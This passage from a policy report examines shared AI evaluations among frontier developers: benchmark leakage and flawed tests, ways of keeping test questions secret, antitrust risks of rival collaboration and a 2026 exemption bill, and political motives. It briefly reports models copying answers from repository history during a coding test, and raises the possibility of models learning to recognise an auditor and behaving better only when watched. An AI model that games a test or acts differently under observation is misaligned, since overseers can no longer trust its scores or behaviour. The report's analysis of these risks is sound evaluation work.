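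That second audit was about faulty tasks, not contamination. Some tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass, so scores could be too low or too high. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of a separate problem. It found that some models were copying solutions from the software's recorded history during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Models could do this without having seen the answers in training.

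SWE-bench is only indirect evidence that tests leak from shared exercises. Its problems and their fixes were public from the start, in places where many developers collect training data, so no participant had to leak anything. The audits show that models learn public tests, but they are much weaker evidence about whether eight organisations could keep a private test secret.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

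FrontierMath is a closer comparison because its problems are mostly private. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems. Epoch can test any developer's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test while its rivals could not.

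OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but a developer could still use them to choose between training methods, and outsiders could not check whether it had. Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It later added a harder set, Tier 4, and kept some of those problems from OpenAI completely.

If access had helped OpenAI's models, one would expect them to do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the results separately:

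| Model | Problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18 per cent (5 of 28) | 50 per cent (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25 per cent | 55 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52 per cent | 42 per cent |

Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro results, meaning no sign that the model had adapted to the questions OpenAI could see. For GPT-5.4 Pro, neither difference was statistically significant. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the held-out groups are small and may be easier than the others, which would hide a modest benefit from access. A stronger check would compare how other developers' models did on the same two groups, since those developers had seen neither.

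The dispute arose from a bilateral deal, so avoiding shared exercises would not have prevented it. OpenAI's rivals would have had less to complain about if several developers had jointly paid for the test and none had been able to see it.

### Protections and their limits

A held-out test keeps its questions from every developer, but people then have to trust whoever writes it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that private evaluations bring risks of their own. Truong and colleagues describe one such risk, that a company that writes tests and also sells services to developers may shape the tests to suit its clients. They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing the design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. A developer could then object to a badly designed test before joining, without seeing the questions.

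They also use economic theory to explain why secrecy can help. If a developer knows how an evaluator will score its AI model, it can put all its effort into raising that score. If the evaluator may choose between two scoring rules, a cautious developer has to prepare for both. Whether this helps depends on the economic model, and in particular on whether developers in it respond to a known test by gaming it or by making real improvements.

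Writing new questions for each round limits the damage from any one leak. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test about once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles, because a shrinking gap may mean the semi-private ones have leaked. Truong and colleagues illustrate the need for new questions with an old example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. New questions cost money every time, though, and if they are harder or easier than the last set, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether models have improved.

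Some tests have no answers to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were unresolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent with a budget of $300 per problem. Such a test could suit a shared exercise well, but it works only where a computer can check a new answer, and nobody can automatically check whether a model gave sensible advice to a delusional user. A conjecture also becomes an ordinary question with a public answer once someone publishes a proof.

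A neutral host can run the tests so that participants never exchange files. NIST, the US standards agency, has long done this for face recognition. It tests all the vendors' algorithms under the same conditions, on images that it keeps secret, often even after the evaluation ends. Developers of leading AI models rarely let them leave their own servers, so a host usually has to send the questions to the developer. In the worked example, a host would reduce the number of organisations holding the file from eight to one, but every tested developer would still receive the prompts. METR's methods for keeping the four companies' secrets apart do not solve this problem, because they stop information from passing between companies but do not hide METR's prompts from the company being tested.

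Zero-data-retention agreements, which ARC Prize uses, bar the developer from keeping the prompts, but the evaluator must trust the developer to comply. Secure computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. *TRUCE* describes a system for testing a model without revealing the questions to the model's owner or the model to the evaluator. One version uses confidential computing, in which special hardware runs a program without letting the computer's owner inspect it. According to the paper, this adds negligible overhead.

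Both sides would still have to trust the hardware and check that the sealed program does what they agreed. The method also works better for a fixed list of questions than for red teaming, where testers read each answer before deciding what to try next and may want to discuss a strange result with the developer's staff. No joint exercise so far appears to have used the method.

Participants can also share results or methods without sharing their test questions, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Anthropic had some extra protection against leaks through OpenAI's servers because its automated auditor improvised each conversation from short instructions. If OpenAI had trained on those conversations, its models would still have faced different ones the next time. But the models might have learned to recognise the auditor's style and behave better only when it was present.

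Anthropic does not seem to have worried much about losing its advantage, since it was already publishing some of its alignment tests. Bowman and colleagues do not mention leaks among their reasons for keeping such exercises a small part of Anthropic's testing. OpenAI puts more weight on secrecy in programming tests. After its first SWE-bench audit, it promised to keep investing in privately written tests and asked companies and universities to do the same. The fear may therefore affect which tests a developer brings to a shared exercise more than whether it joins.

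### Easier tests, but better-checked ones

In a pilot, their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean government institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public tests: primary-school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish good models from one another. But they chose them to learn how to run tests together, and no developer had to approve the choice, so the pilot doesn't show that developers would dilute shared tests by insisting on easy ones.

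METR's shared exercise in 2026 is better evidence on this point, and it suggests that dilution is avoidable. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, mostly with tests it had developed itself. When a common evaluator chooses the questions, eight companies do not have to agree on each one.

The pilot also gave a good reason to share tests. All three institutes ran the mathematics test in nearly the same way, but their scores at first differed by more than 5 percentage points. They exchanged code and records of the model's answers and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number differently. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. If Singapore had worked alone, it might have published the lower score and attributed errors in its software to the model.

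On the reading test, the American institute gave the model more detailed instructions and let it reason before answering. The model scored 82.7, almost 10 points above the British institute's result. Neither result was wrong, but a reader who saw only one would have had little idea how much the method mattered.

Secrecy makes this kind of checking harder. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42 per cent of the test. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but very few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could look for mistakes in them. A developer that carefully avoids contamination can still get a misleading score if the answer key is wrong.

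Publication doesn't guarantee repairs either. SWE-bench Verified had been public for about 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's check of the whole public set of SWE-bench Pro, which found that between 15 and 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. The outsider reported this to the test's maintainers and got no reply.

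## The view that competition law keeps developers out, and the view that it does not

Agreements between rivals can attract scrutiny under competition law (antitrust law in the US), and most multi-party exercises involve some agreement among rivals, even if only on shared terms. Lawyers may therefore advise developers against working together, even when the developers trust each other with their tests. One view is that developers prefer bilateral testing for this reason. METR and UK AISI do not sell AI models, so a developer's contract with either of them is unlikely to restrict competition. The opposing view is that genuine safety testing is already lawful, and that developers that cite the law have other reasons for staying out.

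### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually judge an agreement in one of two ways. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it, such as cheaper or better products.

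Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that decides by itself to delay a model does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then make the same choice. Felstead gives the example of OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. The promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and that consent might create an unlawful agreement to limit output.

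It is also unclear how much weight a court would give to safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to protect the public from dangerous work. One expert on the panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from offsetting lost competition with gains in safety. A developer could reply that a safer model is a better product. That reply is probably more convincing for joint testing, which helps each company improve what it sells, than for a joint delay, which keeps a product off the market.

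The penalties are large enough to worry a company's lawyers, because private plaintiffs who win can normally recover three times their losses.

### Four acts in rising order of risk

Sharing a test method carries the least risk. When Anthropic publishes an alignment test for anyone to use, it makes no agreement with a rival. Two developers that swap methods in private do make an agreement, but a method for detecting deception reveals little about prices, customers or plans. The risk grows if several large developers make the method an industry standard, because they could choose one that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. One member of the Chamber's panel points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

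Testing each other's released models is a little riskier, though a court would very probably apply the rule of reason and find benefits. Customers can already use these models, so the testers learn little that others in the market could not, and both companies still set their own prices and launch dates. The terms could still cause trouble if, for example, two developers promised not to publish unflattering results about each other, because that would keep useful information from their customers. Anthropic and OpenAI saw each other's 2025 findings before publication, but both still published unfavourable results.

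Exchanging facts about unreleased models carries more legal risk. Suppose one developer learns that a rival's next model is weaker than expected and won't be ready until spring. It can then postpone its own launch without fear of losing customers, who wait longer for a better product. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to the exchange, but a plaintiff could also use the exchange as evidence that the two companies had secretly agreed to slow down. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, technical details of a vulnerability or an attack resemble the cybersecurity information that companies already share, while discussions of capabilities, release timing and training investment come closer to what the law forbids.

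A developer can reduce this risk by describing only the flaw it found, not the model's abilities or schedule. It can also give the facts to a common evaluator. METR's barriers between the four companies in its 2026 exercise probably gave them some protection against antitrust claims as well as against each other. That protection would disappear if an evaluator passed the rivals' plans between them.

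Agreeing to delay a release carries the greatest antitrust risk. Felstead describes a scheme in which developers notify one another when a model fails a safety threshold, and all stop similar work until they have dealt with the danger. He thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily treat it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic restraint of trade. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight reaches a similar conclusion about agreements to slow development.

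Developers could turn a shared evaluation into an agreement of this kind without meaning to. If five developers agree not to release any model until it passes a common test, they have jointly restricted what reaches the market. They can avoid the problem by letting each company decide how to respond to the results. Neither the 2025 exercise nor METR's required participants to act on the findings.

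| Act | Likely approach of a court | What makes it riskier | What makes it safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test method | Rule of reason, or no case at all if the developer simply publishes it | Making the method a standard that excludes smaller rivals | Publishing it for everyone |
| Testing each other's released models | Rule of reason | A promise to hide bad results | Each company publishes its own findings |
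| Exchanging facts about unreleased models | Rule of reason, with a risk that the exchange becomes evidence of a secret agreement | Details of capabilities, spending or launch dates | Sharing only the flaw, or using a common evaluator |
| Agreeing to delay release | Possibly condemned outright | A common date or a binding test | Each company decides alone |

### The case that the law deters developers

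Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of a competition case can deter developers, even if their fears are unfounded. He does not claim that most safety work is illegal.

A small legal risk can be enough to keep a developer out of a joint safety exercise, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a developer thinks that an exercise has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million. The expected cost is $5 million. If the company values what it would learn at $2 million, it will stay out, even if the exercise would be worth $100 million to the public. With these invented figures, a lawyer could be 99 per cent sure that the exercise would not lead to a lawsuit and still advise against joining.

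Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by writers from the Law Reform Institute, describes how this caution works inside companies. Whether a collaboration is legal can depend heavily on its exact facts, so lawyers need time to review it, and a busy researcher may give up on contacting a counterpart at another company. Small companies with few lawyers have even more difficulty. In off-the-record meetings, employees of some leading developers often say that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason companies do not collaborate more. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that risk-averse legal teams would block significant cooperation between ordinary employees of rival companies without some guidance or a safe harbour.

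Off-the-record remarks are hard to check, and the Law Reform Institute had an interest in the outcome because it had contributed to and supported a bill on the subject. The article also concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may help keep the leading companies apart. But developers have made the same complaint publicly. In a 2024 submission to the US government, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which forms of safety coordination the law permits.

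In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. According to Felstead, the agencies considered the guidelines outdated, but Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against withdrawing them. The guidelines did not deal with AI, and withdrawing them did not change the Sherman Act, but lawyers no longer had an official document to rely on when approving joint projects.

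The clearest public evidence of caution comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information, though Felstead found very few public details of how this works. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's to copy some of its abilities cheaply. Just Security reports that he said members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation by Chinese companies, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

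This testimony is good evidence that antitrust law affects what rivals say to each other, but it was not about evaluation. To counter distillation, developers might have to act together to refuse certain customers or restrict access to new models, and either step looks much more like a restraint of trade than a safety test does. Even so, legal caution had not stopped all cooperation against distillation. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese copying.

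Competition law may matter more for the time that evaluators get. Just Security describes an executive order that calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. Several developers might allow more time if their rivals did too, but a developer that did so alone would lose ground. They could agree to allow more time, but that agreement would delay all their products and so expose them to the greatest legal risk. The law may be part of why outside evaluators get so little time before a launch, though short testing periods need not keep a developer out of a shared exercise.

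### The case that safety work is already lawful

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September 2026 that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to sell safe products. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws were sufficient to deal with dangerous or unvetted products and contained no exemption for AI. Her remark is less direct support for the view that competition law does not keep developers out, because she was talking more about the companies' duties than about their freedom to test together. These remarks all appear in the Mondaq article.

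Some practising lawyers agree. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E describes several existing routes to joint safety work and argues that developers have more room for it than the public debate suggests. The Chamber asked its panel about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the panel also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. Experts who think existing law can separate good agreements of that kind from bad ones would presumably see even less need to exempt testing.

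Developers' lawyers have some reason not to rely on these assurances. A remark at a conference or on a podcast does not bind a court, and Kanter's leaves open the difficult question of what counts as "legitimate". Officials also change quickly. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but that his team was monitoring collaboration between AI companies and still had to crack down on unlawful collaboration. He had recently replaced Gail Slater, and by September Woodward was in charge. A company that began a two-year programme of joint tests because of one official's assurance might have to defend it to a successor.

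### The request for a waiver

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a limited antitrust exemption so that AI companies could work together more closely on safety. Five days later, Woodward said that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, which carries a Bloomberg report in Spanish.

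Although there had been no meeting, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that same week that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to the way airlines help each other with safety. He did not say that the work included testing, but the three companies had evidently started it without waiting for the Justice Department's permission.

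It is hard to establish what contacts followed. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. It is unclear which companies did this or when. They may have gone to the FTC rather than Woodward's department, or made some of the approaches before he spoke. No developer appears to have announced asking either agency to review a joint testing plan.

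Critics mostly responded to the companies' request for permission to slow down, the act that carries the most legal risk. Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Neither objection bears much on whether a developer may join a shared evaluation. Amodei's own first step, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already pledged to accept, requires no agreement between rivals.

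### Existing protections and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research and development. If a project qualifies, courts must apply the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. A successful plaintiff recovers only the actual damage, so the customers in the earlier example would get $50 million instead of $150 million. A company that wins may also recover its legal fees. Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the statute covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint delay. He suggests that Congress extend it to delays with a clear safety trigger and a time limit.

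Just Security argues that this statute is rarely useful for AI security because companies have to notify the government of a formal arrangement, while researchers often need to talk quickly and informally. The objection is fair for a researcher who has just found a dangerous flaw in several companies' models, but less persuasive for a planned exercise with written terms, such as METR's, where notifying the government would add only modestly to the work of preparing the contracts.

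A developer can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter explaining how the department would apply the law to it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which again matters less for a planned exercise than for an emergency. One of the Chamber's experts wants the agencies to answer more promptly. A favourable letter would reassure a company about the agency that wrote it, but would not stop a customer or competitor from suing.

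The two agencies went further on cybersecurity. In 2014 they found that companies were reluctant to tell each other about attacks because lawyers had warned them about antitrust, and they responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. The statement covers technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack, but not prices, output or business plans. A test that reveals how to break a model's safeguards is similar enough to this technical information for the comparison to be useful, but a model release schedule is not.

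As Just Security points out, a federal policy statement like that one offers no protection against private lawsuits or claims under state law, though the Mondaq article says courts may find such guidance persuasive. Twenty months after the statement, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the sharing of certain cybersecurity information from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some safety research exchanged between AI developers, but he considers it too uncertain to rely on. According to Just Security, the Act doesn't cover the current risks.

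The 2015 law was close to expiring. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in early November that 35 industry groups wanted Congress to extend it before a temporary renewal ran out in December. In mid-November, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) also described the law as close to expiring.

### The bill of July 2026

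On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a similar exemption for AI. Under U.S. Congress' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), two or more organisations outside the federal government could exchange information or help each other with six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by certain foreign states, where it seriously threatens national security
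- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- weak security that creates such a risk or lets those foreign states gain access.

The permitted purposes include "evaluating" and "testing", so the bill would apply directly to some shared exercises. The participants would have to act in good faith, and only an insubstantial part of their activity could serve any other purpose. A company that received information would have to use it for security and maintain reasonable controls to limit other uses. Rivals that test each other's models would probably want such controls anyway to protect their trade secrets.

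Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had met the conditions. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the risks overall. The exemption for sharing information would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of information about prices and costs.

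A repeat of the Anthropic–OpenAI exercise would only partly fit these terms. Tests for help with biological weapons or for sabotage of human oversight would probably qualify, but tests for flattery, false statements about real people or a maths tutor that gives away the answer probably would not. The companies would still have to rely on ordinary antitrust law for the tests that don't qualify.

The exclusive-purpose requirement could also cause difficulties. OpenAI said that it joined the 2025 exercise partly to show that competing laboratories can cooperate. A plaintiff might argue that good publicity, or a better product, was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. The company would then have to prove otherwise, and its lawyers might be nearly as cautious under the new law as under the old one.

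*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) names the Frontier Model Forum and CAISI among the bodies through which companies could cooperate. Of the 14 endorsements it lists, only Google's comes from a developer of leading models. Google said the bill would help the industry collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". The absence of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta is slightly surprising if antitrust law was a major obstacle for them. But companies often support a bill without appearing on its sponsors' list of endorsements, and Anthropic's Amodei called for an antitrust exemption less than two months later.

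### The position in December 2026

Neither version of the bill appears to have become law by December. The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no further action as of late August. There is no sign of a later vote on H.R. 9914 or on the Senate version, S. 5105.

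Another route was the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, though the headline suggests that the exemption did not survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the bill at the start of December, and describes a push to add chip export restrictions to it.

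The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. This bill has supporters in both parties, and two of them, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, help lead a new House caucus on AI safety, so a second attempt is likely.

The agencies have also been slow to replace the old guidelines. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, they asked for public comments in February 2026 and closed the consultation in May. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. RAND and several other research organisations asked for guidance on AI in particular. Woodward said in September that the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November,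 and neither agency appears to have issued any by December.

### Whether lawyers' caution decides participation

There is fairly good evidence that lawyers advise developers to be careful. Meserole described the effect on the Frontier Model Forum's discussions, and Anthropic asked for guidance as early as 2024. It is much harder to show that competition law decides whether a developer joins an exercise. A developer that accepted all the other terms and then withdrew on antitrust advice would be evidence of this, as would a rise in participation after the agencies clarified the law, but neither seems to have happened publicly.

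Developers still cooperated after the agencies withdrew their guidance in December 2024, which suggests that official guidance was not essential. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models that summer, and four developers joined METR's exercise in early 2026. Uncertainty about the law did not prevent these three efforts. This evidence is limited, however, because other things changed during those years, including the models' abilities, and the withdrawal may have prevented exercises that never became public.

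Competition law may have affected the form of these exercises. Felstead raises the possibility that Anthropic and OpenAI kept to released models in 2025 partly because they feared that regulators would look harder at work on unreleased ones. That is plausible, but the wish to protect trade secrets would also explain the choice. In METR's exercise, four rivals provided access to unreleased models while the same law was in force. They gave that access to METR and not to each other, which reduced both the antitrust risk and the danger to their secrets, so comparing the two exercises can't show which concern mattered more.

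Lawyers also have other reasons to object. Holland & Knight's list of legal problems with agreements to slow development includes trade secrets, export controls and liability. Several of these would also arise in a shared evaluation. A company that says it stayed out "for legal reasons" may therefore mean something other than competition law. Musk, for example, objected to cross-testing because of liability.

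Developers may also cite the law because it sounds better than saying they feared an embarrassing result. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the July bill, said that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Clear guidance on joint testing would help show whether developers' legal fears are real. If they still refused to let rivals test unreleased models after the agencies had approved it, competition law could hardly have been their main objection.

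## The view that developers join to answer political pressure or to shape the rules

Lawyers' caution can explain why a developer stays out of a shared exercise, but not why one joins. On the political view, developers join for reasons that have little to do with the tests themselves. Some holders of this view think that incidents, employees, customers and governments have made it hard to refuse. Others think that large developers join to write standards that suit them and burden smaller rivals. Both could be true of the same company, since a government that demands rules often asks the largest companies to help draft them.

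### The case that refusal has become costly

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a gentle form of this pressure, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. On this account, a developer lets outsiders test its models partly because a rival already does and job candidates have noticed.

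Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and his account makes his company look good. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, so rivals could overestimate how much it matters to recruits. But on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, Altman promised to match it, so a rival's public commitment can influence a developer.

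Developers also face growing pressure from their current and former employees. In September 2026 one researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a former Google DeepMind researcher made a similar warning days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says was to improve the model's security and alignment.

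Governments have reacted to particular incidents. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate to require leading developers operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models. On the same day, it published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a definition of the companies the law would cover.

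There is less evidence of pressure from customers. Tam's *United States*, a law-firm guide to the new rules, advises businesses to check their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. Some businesses may therefore ask developers for proof of outside testing, but the advice doesn't show that many do.

Developers can often answer political pressure without a shared exercise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked genuinely independent audits. A company under pressure will try the easiest response first, and publishing a document is easier than letting outsiders examine an unreleased model.

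A supporter of this view could reply that a shared exercise makes refusal more visible. Outsiders don't know how many evaluators a developer has turned away, but if three leading companies join a public exercise, journalists will ask about the fourth. METR's 2026 exercise gives this reply limited support, because METR let companies leave in secret, which removed much of the embarrassment of leaving. xAI did not take part but still signed the White House Accord in September, alongside the four participants.

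The companies rarely say that they are giving in to pressure. Amodei stresses that Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily and before any rival had agreed to. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was a little more open about the public audience at the signing of the Accord, where he stressed the need to build confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

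### The case that large developers want to write the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times he disputes which companies should have a say in them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

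David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, makes the economic version of the argument. He called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. In his view, a large company with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs of tests and audits, but a business with many small custom models cannot. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A hypothetical required audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $50 billion a year, but 10 per cent from one that earns $50 million.

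Koenig reported in October that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", business slang for protecting a company from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leader stay ahead. Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself, whatever its leaders sincerely believe.

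A large developer may also want to influence the rules because it expects worse ones otherwise. The new Democratic majority in Congress might get help from some Republicans, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the Democrats are likely to face an uphill battle. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. A company might support audits, which are mild compared with a ban, to make the ban look unnecessary.

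In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and that the company has tried to put prudence before profit. His November proposals give him a better answer. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants federal law to set only a minimum, so that states could be stricter, and he wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the rules. A company looking for legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But neither provision answers Sacks's objection, because a rich company can also bear stricter state laws and lawsuits more easily than a poorer one.

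Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies with a threshold. Under the Illinois audit law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $5 million audit would cost any covered company at most 1 per cent of its revenue. The drawback is that small models can be dangerous too. Axios notes that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise, which may have few safeguards.

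The entrenchment argument explains the developers' lobbying better than it explains the exercises held so far. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they imposed nothing on Cohere or anyone else, and neither did the four participants in METR's exercise. At most, these exercises may have set precedents that a regulator could later apply to smaller companies. A permanent body that sets industry standards would be much more useful to a company that wanted to burden its rivals, and three of the largest developers have been trying to create one.

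### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation to test leading AI models before the public could use them. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

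Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed publicly on 15 September that the three companies were working on it.

Amodei's September plan is compatible with such a body. In its second step, leading developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that companies should start voluntarily because laws take time, and that embedded evaluators would help by making each company's compliance verifiable. He accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

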